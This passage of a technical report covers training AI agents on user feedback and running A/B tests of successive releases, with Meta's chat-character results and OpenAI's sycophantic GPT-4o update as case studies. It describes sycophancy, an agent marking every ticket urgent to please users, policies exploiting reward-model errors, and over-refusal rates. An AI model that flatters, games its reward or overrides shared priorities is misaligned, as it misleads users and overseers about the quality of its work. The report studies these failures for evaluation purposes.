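The argument fails for harm that users don't notice. Suppose Composer adds a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's accounts. The programmer keeps the code and moves on to the next feature, so both of Cursor's signals are positive. If the flaw takes 30 days to find, a model updated every five hours could by then have had 144 updates, each rewarding similar code. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* describes two tools that Cursor released in September 2026, one that looks for security faults in a company's code and another that watches for failures after a change goes live. There would be little demand for these tools if programmers reliably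 caught such problems when they accepted an edit.

Some harm also falls on people who give no feedback. An agent that handles employees' IT requests could learn to mark every ticket as urgent, because employees like fast help. Each employee would be satisfied, but the IT team could no longer tell which tickets were urgent. The employees' ratings and follow-up messages would not reveal this problem.

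Training on real use therefore needs checks that do not depend on the user's reaction. Cursor could add security scans to the reward, and the invented company could have its IT staff review a random sample of tickets.

A later account from Cursor, *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), also describes a less direct use of feedback. The company sorts thumbs ratings, comments and its own engineers' reports into kinds of weakness, then builds tests and difficult training tasks that target them. Many of these tasks have an objective check, such as whether a program passes its tests after the agent has restored a missing feature. User feedback then influences what the model practises, while the tests determine whether it succeeded. This makes it harder for the model to succeed by pleasing users with bad work, but the tests can also have gaps, as the cache file showed.

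### Longer tasks

Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, but agents are taking on longer work. Cursor weighted the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7, a model it trained with SpaceXAI, towards problems that take many hours. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a Cursor product from September 2026 that keeps track of a piece of work for months and divides it among up to thousands of agents.

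Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result rather than a single edit. Suppose the invented company's agent starts preparing for new employees by ordering laptops, creating accounts and booking training, which takes 60 steps over two weeks for each employee. A manager's rating at the end would be more informative than a click on a ticket number, because the manager knows whether the new employee could start work on the first day. But with 100 new employees a month and a rating rate of 2.8%, the company would get about three ratings a month. Even if every manager responded, it would get only 100 ratings for 6,000 steps.

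Developers can fill in missing ratings by training a model on the available ones to predict users' satisfaction, as *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) does for coding agents. The predictions would share any selection bias in the ratings, and they would still apply to whole tasks rather than individual steps.

Long tasks also conflict with fast updates. At Cursor's fastest pace, the model could change 67 times during a two-week task. The final rating would apply to work by many versions, most of which the company had already replaced. The company could keep one version throughout each task, but the data would be two weeks old when the rating arrived.

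The company could learn more from each task by checking each part as it finishes. The IT team can confirm that the laptop arrived, the account system can record whether the first login worked, and the manager can approve the training plan before the agent books anything. If the new employee then can't log in on the first day, the engineers need to examine only the few steps that set up the account.

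## How to design an A/B comparison of two policies

A company can test whether a new policy serves employees better than the old one by running both at the same time in an A/B test. Comparing this month's figures with last month's won't settle the question, because the tasks and the people asking change too. In an A/B test, the company still has to choose whom to assign, what to measure and when to stop, and a bad choice can give the wrong answer even if the assignment is random. It should write these choices down before the test starts, while nobody can see which of them would favour the new policy.

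### The question

The invented company might ask whether replacing the current policy with the new one would raise the share of successful tasks by at least five percentage points. The question specifies the two versions, the outcome and the smallest improvement worth having, which determines the sample size. If the company only wanted a cheaper model, it would ask instead whether the new version was at most, say, two percentage points worse.

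Everything except the policy should stay the same in both arms. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft trained one model to replace the separate models behind Copilot's code suggestions. When Microsoft changed only the model, users dismissed 12% more suggestions. In another test, it also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, and users dismissed 10% fewer. One of those display changes, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, cut dismissals by 22% with the model unchanged. If the invented company gave one arm both a new policy and a redesigned thumbs button, it couldn't separate the policy's effect from the button's.

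### Users, teams, conversations or tasks

Companies usually randomise users, as Gong and colleagues and both Meta teams did. Each person then sees only one version, so the company can measure slow effects, such as whether people come back. The drawback for the invented company is that it has only 800 employees to assign.

The company could randomise its 10,000 monthly tasks instead. Each employee's habits would then affect both arms about equally, which makes the comparison more precise. But each employee would be dealing with two agents. Someone who gets a false ticket number from one version on Monday may distrust the other on Tuesday, and if they stop using the agent, the company can't tell which version made them stop. Randomising conversations has the same problem, and it suits short, self-contained questions better than work that continues for days.

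The standard analysis also assumes that there is no interference, meaning that one person's version doesn't affect another person's results. *PageLLM* (2025) describes a test of a language model for product search with over 10 million shoppers, which assigned traffic by user ID to keep the arms from affecting each other. That is reasonable for shoppers, who seldom use each other's search results. But colleagues forward the agent's answers and read its replies in shared channels, and both versions may draw on the same stored notes. If 10% of the answers that people in each arm rely on come from the other arm's version, the measured difference is 80% of the true one, and the company would need about 1.6 times as many tasks to detect it.

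If the two versions compete for a shared resource, an A/B test can show a difference where there is no real benefit. Suppose tickets wait four hours on average, and the new version marks all of its tickets as urgent. The IT team handles those first, so they wait two hours and the old version's tickets wait six. The test shows a gain of four hours. Once the company releases the new version to everyone, every ticket is urgent and the average wait is four hours again.

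Randomising whole teams reduces the sharing of answers between people using different versions, but it doesn't help with a queue that serves the whole company. In that case, the company could switch everyone between the two versions from week to week, in random order, and compare the weeks. A twelve-week test would have only 12 units, and tickets left over from one week would affect the next.

### A fair test with a misleading metric

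Suppose the new version is slightly worse than the old one but has a warmer tone, so employees are more inclined to reward its good answers with a thumbs-up. With the rating chances used earlier for the old version, 10,000 tasks in each arm would give these results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80% | 78% |
| Chance that a good response gets a rating | 1% | 1.5% |
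| Chance that a bad response gets a rating | 10% | 10% |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 117 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 220 |
| Approval share | 29% | 35% |

The worse version scores six points higher. Random assignment makes the employees and their tasks comparable, but not the ratings, because each version affects which employees leave a rating. A larger test would not remove this bias and would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

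Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe similar mistakes drawn from thousands of experiments at Microsoft. In one experiment, MSN moved a group of links higher up its home page, and the share of views that led to a click fell by 40%, because clicks rose by 74% but views rose by 200%. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator of a ratio separately. In the example above, the company would see 280 ratings in one arm and 337 in the other. If we ignore clustering, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the approval shares aren't comparable.

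The new version would correctly look worse on thumbs-down per task, at 2.2% compared with 2.0% for the old one. But if the warmer tone also made employees more forgiving, so that they rated only 8% of bad responses, the new version would get 176 thumbs-down and look better on that measure too.

The main metric should therefore not depend on who chooses to leave a rating. Reopened tickets and reviewers' verdicts on random tasks, both suggested earlier, meet this condition. A survey is harder to get right. Gong and colleagues sent one to about 200 of the most active users in the arm with the new model and got 25 replies. Three people thought suggestions were better than in previous weeks, and 22 saw no difference. The respondents knew they were in an experiment and were comparing from memory, and nobody surveyed the other arm. It would be more informative to ask people in both arms the same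 question about one randomly chosen task, and to check that the response rates are similar.

### Breadth and depth

For a chat product with no tickets to reopen, Nie and colleagues at Meta measured engagement in two ways:

- **Engagement breadth** is the share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user engaged with the product, averaged over all users in the arm.
- **Engagement depth** is the arm's total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all.

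Breadth counts everyone whom chance put in the arm, including people who never used the product. Depth leaves those people out, and the version being tested can influence who they are. Suppose a new version keeps all the old users as active as before and also attracts 100 people who would otherwise have stayed away:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
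| Users who engaged | 500 | 600 |
| Messages | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Depth (messages per engaged user) | 20 | 17.5 |
| Messages per assigned user | 10 | 10.5 |

Depth falls by 12.5%, although nobody sent fewer messages. Conversely, a version that drove away its 100 least active users would increase depth. Dmitriev and colleagues report a real case from Bing. Sessions per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of link and among people who didn't, but not overall. The new version had moved some people from the first group to the second. They were less active than the rest of the group they left and more active than the group they joined, so both averages went up.

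Dividing total engagement by all assigned users avoids the problem. When breadth and depth rise together, as they did in most of Meta's tests, a loss of light users is less likely to explain the rise in depth, because it would tend to lower breadth. Even then, neither measure shows whether the conversations helped people.

The team reports each result as a percentage lift, which depends on dividing one uncertain average by another. To get a confidence interval, it uses Fieller's method, which keeps every ratio r for which

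(new average − r × old average)² ≤ 1.96² × (variance of new average + r² × variance of old average)

The resulting interval may be asymmetric. It accounts for chance variation in both averages, but it can't correct for a change in which users count as engaged.

### Guardrails and checks

A release must not go ahead if a guardrail metric gets worse, even if the main metric improves. For the staff agent, guardrails could include response time, the share of tickets marked urgent, the share sent to the wrong team, and how often the agent discloses confidential information. Guardrails should cover known ways of pleasing users at the users' expense. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage in its A/B test, but had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy.

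Many companies let a version pass if no guardrail metric gets significantly worse. Small tests pass this rule most easily because they can detect only large changes. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test in which page views rose by 0.5%, a meaningful amount for MSN. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, so the lack of a significant result was no evidence that page views had stayed the same.

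A stricter rule is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the whole confidence interval to be better than that. In Copilot's test of the new model with the display changes, the amount of code that users accepted and kept for 30 seconds fell by 3.25%, with a margin of error of 5.67 percentage points. The loss isn't statistically significant, but it could be as large as 8.9%. A company willing to accept a loss of up to 5% would need a larger test to rule out a worse one. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equal, and they also consider how wide the intervals are and what hands-on testing found.

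Measuring more metrics makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant difference by chance. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were really the same, and companies usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. With 12 independent metrics and two identical versions, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, which gives 0.4% here. The 10% drop in dismissed suggestions had a p-value of 4.5%, so it is no longer significant after the correction, while the model's faster responses easily remain so. If a company names a single main metric before the test, it doesn't need to correct that metric for the others.

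The company also has to check that each arm contains the expected number of people. If 440 employees are logged in one arm and 360 in the other after an even split, something has probably gone wrong, because chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. When MSN tested a longer slide show, it found that engagement had dropped and that people were missing from the new arm. Its bot filter had removed some real users because they clicked so much. If the new version encourages people to rate more, the invented company could repeat this mistake by excluding heavy raters as suspected attackers.

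### Sample size

To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

observations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the approval shares of 29% and 35%, before rounding, n is about 900 ratings. The staff agent gets 280 ratings a month, or about 140 per arm, so the test would take over six months.

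The formula assumes that the observations are independent. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* warns against assuming that the usual formulas for standard deviation and power apply. Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people click often and others never do. If each user contributes m observations and the correlation between two observations from the same user is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

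1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The test of heart reactions by Han and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They assigned users at random but calculated significance as if each prompt were an independent trial. Taking a million prompts in each arm and a heart rate of 0.1%, the baseline version would get 1,000 hearts, and the version with the smaller heart reward, 9.7% more, or 1,097. The difference in rates is 0.0097 percentage points and its standard error is

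√(2 × 0.00105 × 0.99895 / 1,000,000) = 0.0046 percentage points

Dividing one by the other gives a z-score of about 2.1, above the 1.96 needed for significance, and a p-value of 3.4%.

If each user sent ten prompts and the correlation within a user was 0.02, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.18, enough to push the result below the threshold. Uneven use increases the variance further. If half the users sent one prompt and the other half sent 19, the average would still be ten, but the factor would be 1.34, because most prompts would come from the heavy users.

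| | Smaller heart reward | Larger heart reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in hearts | 9.7% | 28% |
| z-score if prompts are independent | 2.12 | 5.87 |
| z-score with ten prompts per user | 1.95 | 5.40 |
| z-score with uneven use | 1.83 | 5.06 |

The paper doesn't give the number of prompts per user or the correlation, so these values are only illustrations. But there are other reasons to doubt the smaller result. The test compared two new versions with the baseline, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 2.5%. Even with independent prompts, a million per arm gives only a 56% chance of detecting a true rise of 9.7%. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that when such a weak test finds a significant effect, it tends to exaggerate it. They also describe a key Bing metric that improved with a p-value of 2.9%, but the improvement was no longer significant when the team repeated the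 test with twice the traffic.

The 28% rise is much more secure, because clustering would have to multiply the variance by nine to make it non-significant. The rise also makes some gain from the smaller reward plausible, since the two versions differed only in the weight of that reward, but the size of that gain remains uncertain.

Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating one figure per user and then measuring how much those figures vary. That variation already reflects any correlation between a user's messages.

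Clustering also limits what a small company gains from a longer test. With 400 employees per arm, the staff agent handles 5,000 tasks per arm in a month, or 12.5 per employee. If the correlation within an employee is 0.05, these tasks give about as much precision as 3,200 independent tasks. Six months would give 30,000 tasks per arm, equivalent to only about 6,400 independent tasks, and the equivalent could not exceed 8,000 however long the test ran with these employees. Randomising 40 teams of 20 instead of individual employees would reduce precision further. With a correlation of 0.02 within each team, a month's 5,000 tasks per arm would be equivalent to about 840 independent tasks.

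Meta balances speed, risk and precision by putting 10% of users in each arm, which is enough when there are millions of users. At the invented company, 10% is only 80 employees per arm, and the variance of the estimated difference would be five times as high as with an even split of all 800. If the company fears serious errors, it can first try the new policy on a few employees for several days and then begin the real test with an even split.

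### Using past behaviour to reduce noise

Much of the variation between employees existed before the test. Some always have difficult laptop problems, while others only ask about leave. A method called CUPED (controlled experiment using pre-experiment data) removes the part of this variation that past behaviour can predict. For each employee, the company replaces the outcome Y with

Y − θ × (X − average X)

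where X is the same measure from before the test and θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Suppose 70% of an employee's tasks go well during the test, compared with 60% before it, when the company average was 80%. With θ at 0.5, the adjusted figure is 70% + 0.5 × 20 points, or 80%. The adjustment recognises that this employee usually has harder problems.

Because random assignment gives both arms about the same average X, the CUPED adjustment hardly changes the expected difference between them, but it reduces the noise. The fraction of variance that remains is 1 minus the square of the correlation between X and Y. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013) cut the variance by about 50% on Bing's experimentation system, equivalent to doubling the number of users. Microsoft's experimentation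 team describes CUPED as an industry standard that makes real effects easier to detect without increasing the risk of a wrong decision.

Halving the variance requires a correlation of about 0.7 between the earlier data and the outcome. Thumbs ratings are unlikely to come close, because most of the 800 employees rated nothing in the previous month. A correlation of 0.2 would remove only 4% of the variance. The share of tickets an employee reopens, or the number of tasks they bring to the agent, is probably steadier from month to month. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (Lin and Crespo, 2024) proposes adding data from the test itself, which often correlates more strongly with the outcome. However, the new version may have influenced that data. If it causes longer conversations, for example, a simple adjustment for conversation length could remove part of the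 effect that the company wants to measure.

### Duration and stopping

Like Meta's tests, most of the Copilot tests ran for at least a week. Some ran for two weeks, and the shortest ran for five days. A full week includes each day of the week once. A test of an office agent may need to run for a month, since expense claims and payroll questions often follow a monthly cycle.

Novelty can also look like improvement in a short test. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a tip asking them to add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on those sites rose by about 2%. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the whole increase came from the visit on which people saw the tip, with no detectable effect afterwards. They recommend checking whether an effect shrinks from day to day. A cheerful agent could please employees for a week but irritate them after a month, and a seven-day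 test would end too soon to show this.

The company should set the end date before the test starts and judge the main metric only on that date. If the two versions are equally good, a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Checking on each of the ten working days of a two-week test, and stopping at the first p-value below 5%, raises that chance to about 19%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) notes that constant checking can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 observations, and that a false alarm is eventually certain if the test has no time limit. Extending a test because it narrowly missed significance also raises the false-alarm rate, since it gives the result another chance to cross the threshold.

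Companies have good reasons to look early, though, and Johari and colleagues give a method that allows it. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the two versions differ. If the versions are in fact the same, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The gambler's wealth after n observations corresponds to

Λₙ = ∫ [f_θ(data) / f₀(data)] dH(θ)

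Here f_θ(data) is the probability of the data if the true difference is θ, f₀(data) is its probability if there is no difference, and H weights each possible difference. The company can check as often as it likes and stop when Λₙ reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

In exchange for this freedom, each check requires stronger evidence. If the data are normally distributed and H is a normal distribution centred on zero, a result needs a z-score of at least 3.0 to count at any given check, instead of 1.96. A fixed test is therefore more efficient for a difference of known size. Johari and colleagues show that their method can be faster on average when the size is unknown beforehand, because it detects large differences early. They had a commercial interest, since two of them worked for Optimizely, which provides A/B testing software, and the third advised it. But Adobe has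 also built its testing service on methods of this kind. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues checked these methods on thousands of real experiments.

A simpler compromise is to watch the guardrails every day and stop early only for harm. This can't produce a false claim of improvement, although it will occasionally reject a good version by chance. Gong and colleagues stopped four of their tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions.

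### Comparing answers side by side

Because the invented company has few employees and even fewer ratings, it may learn more from a blind side-by-side comparison. It runs both versions on the same random sample of past tasks, in a test copy of its systems, and shows employees the two results in random order without revealing which version produced each. Each task then yields a judgement, and differences in task difficulty no longer affect the comparison.

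In longer conversations, the second question depends on the first answer. Nie and colleagues had annotators compare two replies at every turn, then continued the conversation with one chosen at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. This kept either model from benefiting from a history made up mainly of its own replies.

If the new version wins 60% of comparisons, a test with 194 comparisons has an 80% chance of showing that it is better than the old one. At five minutes per comparison, that is about 16 hours of work. But a 60% win rate is a large difference. Meta's pre-launch versions beat their predecessors in only 50% to 53% of human comparisons, and detecting a 52.5% win rate takes about 3,100 comparisons.

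Allowing ties can save the company a lot of work. Suppose the new version raises the share of good answers from 80% to 85%, and the judges can always tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose also that only the new version is good on 10% of tasks, only the old version is good on 5%, and the two are equally good or equally bad on the other 85%. If judges must choose a winner, they choose at random on those 85%, and the new version's win rate is only 52.5%. If they can declare a tie, the new version wins two-thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties.

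| Measure | Difference to detect | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval share in an A/B test | 29% against 35% | 900 ratings per arm |
| Reviewers' verdicts on random tasks in an A/B test | 80% against 85% good | 900 tasks per arm |
| Side-by-side comparison, forced choice | 80% against 85% good | 3,100 comparisons |
| Side-by-side comparison, ties allowed | 80% against 85% good | 460 comparisons |
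| Side-by-side comparison, forced choice | 60% win rate | 194 comparisons |

The numbers hold only if the observations are independent, so the company would need more judgements if a few people made most of them. The rule about peeking also applies. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated people choosing between two options at random and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false alarms, while anytime-valid p-values kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

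Side-by-side comparisons miss what happens after someone reads the answer. Nobody acts on the ticket, so a judge can't see that it went to a team that will send it back. The comparison also doesn't show whether people keep using the agent, how a long wait affects them, or what happens to the IT team's queue. Judges may prefer the warmer answer, as users do. Giving judges the relevant policy page and asking about accuracy before asking which answer they prefer overall should reduce this bias.

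A company could also use language models to simulate its employees, which would give it as many observations as it wanted. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, conclude that such a test is correct "only by assumption", whereas a test on people is correct "by design". The assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated users could help most, and checking them requires a pilot study with real people. For the invented company, simulated employees could help find obvious faults before a test on real employees but couldn't replace that test.

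After a successful side-by-side comparison, the company would still need an A/B test to look for harm in actual use. If employees reopen tickets after 10% of tasks, a month-long test with 400 employees in each arm could reliably detect a rise to about 12%, allowing for the clustering assumed above. The test would catch a version that often sends tickets to the wrong team. It would probably miss a rise to 11%, which would mean about 100 more reopened tickets a month after a full release.

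## Testing one release after another, and deciding what to ship

A company that keeps training on feedback runs a series of A/B tests. Each policy learns from feedback from the previous policy's users and then has to beat that policy in a test. Even if every test is sound, the company can end the year with an agent no better than the one it started with.

### Errors that build up along the chain

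Evaluating a policy with the same metric it was trained on is circular. If the invented company trains on thumbs ratings and the new version earns 10% more thumbs-up, the training raised the ratings, but the agent may not be handling tickets any better. The company can avoid this problem at first by comparing versions on an outcome that training didn't reward, such as reopened tickets. But if it ships whichever version has the fewest reopened tickets, release after release, it is selecting for that number, which amounts to a slow form of training. Eventually it may select an agent whose replies discourage people from reopening tickets.

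The mix of users also changes from one release to the next. Suppose half of the 800 employees like brief answers and half like explanations. The first version is brief, and 100 of the people who want explanations stop using it. Of the 700 who remain, 57% prefer brief answers. Their feedback makes the second version even briefer. That version wins its A/B test, and another 150 people who want explanations stop using the agent. Now 73% of users prefer brief answers, although nobody's taste has changed. Assigning all 800 employees to the two arms would help only a little, because people who have stopped using the agent won't notice that a new version suits them better.

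Novelty can produce a gain in every test. If employees enjoy each new version for two weeks and then return to their old opinion, a company with monthly releases and one-week tests could record twelve gains in a year and keep none of them. Habit has the opposite effect, because employees who have learned how to phrase requests for the old version may do worse with a better one until they adjust.

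Small losses also add up when a company compares each release only with the previous one. Suppose a guardrail allows each version to be up to 2% slower than the last. Twelve monthly releases could all pass and still leave the agent 27% slower at the end of the year. The company can prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the response time in January.

### Why shipped gains look too large

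Suppose the company tests many candidates that are exactly as good as the current policy, and the standard error of each test is 1 percentage point. The estimates then follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the company ships a candidate whenever the estimate is positive, it ships half of them, and their average estimate is

∫₀^∞ x · 2φ(x) dx = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, doubled because only the positive half remains. With twelve candidates a year, the company would ship about six and report a total gain of 4.8 points. The true gain would be zero.

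The same rule also exaggerates real effects, though less so when they are large:

| True effect | Share of candidates shipped | Average estimate among those shipped |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 16% | +0.5 points |
| 0 | 50% | +0.8 points |
| +1 point | 84% | +1.3 points |
| +3 points | 99.9% | +3.0 points |

Requiring a statistically significant gain would let through only 2.5% of the candidates with no effect, but those would have an even higher average estimate, +2.3 points. Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates the estimate. If five candidates all have no effect, the highest of their estimates is +1.2 points on average.

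If the company knows roughly how much candidates differ, it can shrink its estimates toward zero. Suppose the true effects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The best guess for any candidate's true effect is then its estimate multiplied by 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 0.2. For an estimate of +2 points, the best guess is a true gain of about 0.4 points.

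### Checking the chain as a whole

Repeating the test removes the inflation without assuming anything about how candidates differ. The company tests the winning candidate again on newly randomized groups and reports only the second estimate. That estimate wasn't selected for being high, so on average it equals the true effect. The company can run the second test during the release by keeping a random group on the old version for another month, which also shows whether a novelty effect has faded.

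A long-term comparison group stays on an old policy for much longer, while everyone else moves from version to version. The difference between the two groups measures the combined effect of all the releases, without adding up the gain from each one. If the invented company kept 80 employees on January's policy, in December it could compare them with the other 720.

However, 80 employees bring only 1,000 tasks a month. With the clustering assumed earlier, a month's data could reliably detect a fall in reopened tickets from 10% to about 6.5%, but not a smaller one. The 80 also have to put up with an older agent for a year, and the company has to keep it running. If the ticket system changes in June and the old policy can't use the new form, the comparison will overstate how much training improved the newer versions. Engineers should therefore repair the old policy's tools, fix serious faults,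 and record when they did so.

Offline tests need fresh data for the same reason that live tests need replication. After engineers have chosen ten versions by their scores on the same 500 questions, some of the improvement will be specific to those questions. Nie and colleagues regularly replaced the prompts in their offline tests of Meta's chat characters and kept them separate from the training prompts. But new prompts can't correct the errors of a reward model that is used both to train and to evaluate the policy. The company also needs an evaluation that is independent of training, such as having reviewers check 300 random tasks every quarter, without using their verdicts to decide which version ships.

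### Meta's eight releases

Few companies have published results for a whole series of releases. Nie and colleagues report a seven-day A/B test for each of the eight versions they deployed after the public launch in July 2024. In the table, the win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's response above the old one's. One reward model was trained on user traffic and the other on internal traffic, meaning conversations that annotators and specialists had with the characters.

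| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (± 0.4) | −2.9% (± 2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
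| 13 | +2.1% (± 0.6) | +19.4% (± 2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (± 2.4) | +11.2% (± 3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (± 0.5) | +5.0% (± 1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. In its detailed results, each measure rose in seven releases, but both rose in only six, because breadth fell slightly in version 8. Both gains were statistically significant in four releases.

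The number of positive results is weak evidence by itself, because if the team deployed only candidates that had done well in a test, most of the published estimates would be positive even if no version was better. The sizes of the gains in versions 11, 13 and 14 are more convincing. In both measures, they were more than five times their standard errors, so selection can have inflated them only slightly.

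A novelty effect is harder to rule out, since each test lasted a week and the paper describes no long-term comparison group. Multiplying the eight results gives a total gain of 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, but nobody measured those totals directly. Nie and colleagues say model updates did not account for all of the overall growth in engagement.

Some of the gains in versions 9 and 10 came from new features rather than from training on user feedback. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. In version 10 the characters began to send images without being asked, which the team considers the main reason for that version's gain.

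### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the worst live result. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores were unreliable. The mechanism resembles the one that inflates shipped gains. A reward score is part quality and part error, so training that strongly favours high scores also favours responses whose errors happen to raise the score.

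The team then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning.

Very little evidence supports the 65% ceiling. Three of the eight releases exceeded it on user traffic, and two of those, versions 11 and 14, were among the most successful. Version 14 came after the team had adopted the ceiling. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling, but version 14 did so only according to a second reward model, which compares two responses directly. That model gave version 14 a win rate of 64.0% and version 12, the failed release, a win rate of 66.8%, a difference of less than three points.

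The gap between user and internal traffic fits the record better. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for every other release. But a team that looks back at a single failure will usually find an unusual number. Even if ten independent indicators were unrelated to success, there would be a 74% chance that at least one was highest for the version that failed. The paper also links the failure to excessive emoji use, but in its detailed results, emojis appear in 16.7% of version 12's responses and 20.2% of version 10's.

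A company could still use such a ceiling to decide which candidates to examine more closely before release, but it shouldn't reject a candidate just for a win rate of 66% or trust one just for a win rate of 64%. The right ceiling also depends on the reward model, so another company can't simply copy Meta's.

### What rising engagement shows

In the A/B tests, most of the new versions led people to use the characters more. This may be because the characters are better company, or because they have become better at keeping people talking. The breadth and depth metrics don't distinguish between these two explanations.

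Other measurements suggest that some of the improvement was real. On user prompts, the share of responses that refused a harmless request fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. In internal tests, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Users who get the character they asked for are better served, and may well stay longer for that reason.

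But engagement can rise while something else gets worse. Between versions 8 and 14, the model's score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70% to 56%. Few people ask a chat character for code, so this probably did users little harm. But a loss that mattered to them, such as worse advice about a quarrel or less sleep, could have gone unnoticed, because the team didn't measure whether people were better off.

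More use is an even poorer sign of success for an office agent. Depth doubles if the agent needs four messages to file a ticket instead of two, and breadth rises if employees come back more often because its repairs don't last. The invented company would do better to count the problems that stay solved, and to treat fewer messages per solved problem as an improvement.

When a product is meant for company or entertainment, no ticket shows whether the user benefited. After six months, the developers could ask people in a long-term comparison group and people on the current version the same questions, such as whether they would like to use the product less. They would need to include people who had stopped using it, since those who remain are the ones it suits.

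### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a release that passed its A/B test and should not have shipped. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to the model since launching it in May 2024. For each, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model.

OpenAI's April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, a signal OpenAI describes as often useful.

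The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had seemed to help when engineers tested it alone, may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs ratings likely amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

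Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while each of two new signals scores the honest response 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If only one new signal is added, with a quarter of the total weight, the honest response still wins by 0.7 to 0.575, so testing each signal separately would find no problem. If both are added with a quarter of the weight each, the flattering response wins by 0.65 to 0.6.

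The finished model generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests of its abilities and behaviour. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. The small number of people who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. That test's measures included thumbs ratings, which were also one of the rewards in training, so this part of the evidence was circular.

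Experienced staff at OpenAI also tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

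The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier and shorter account.

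In that first account, the company blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later one, it puts more emphasis on the combination of changes. The explanations are compatible, but neither account describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

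OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

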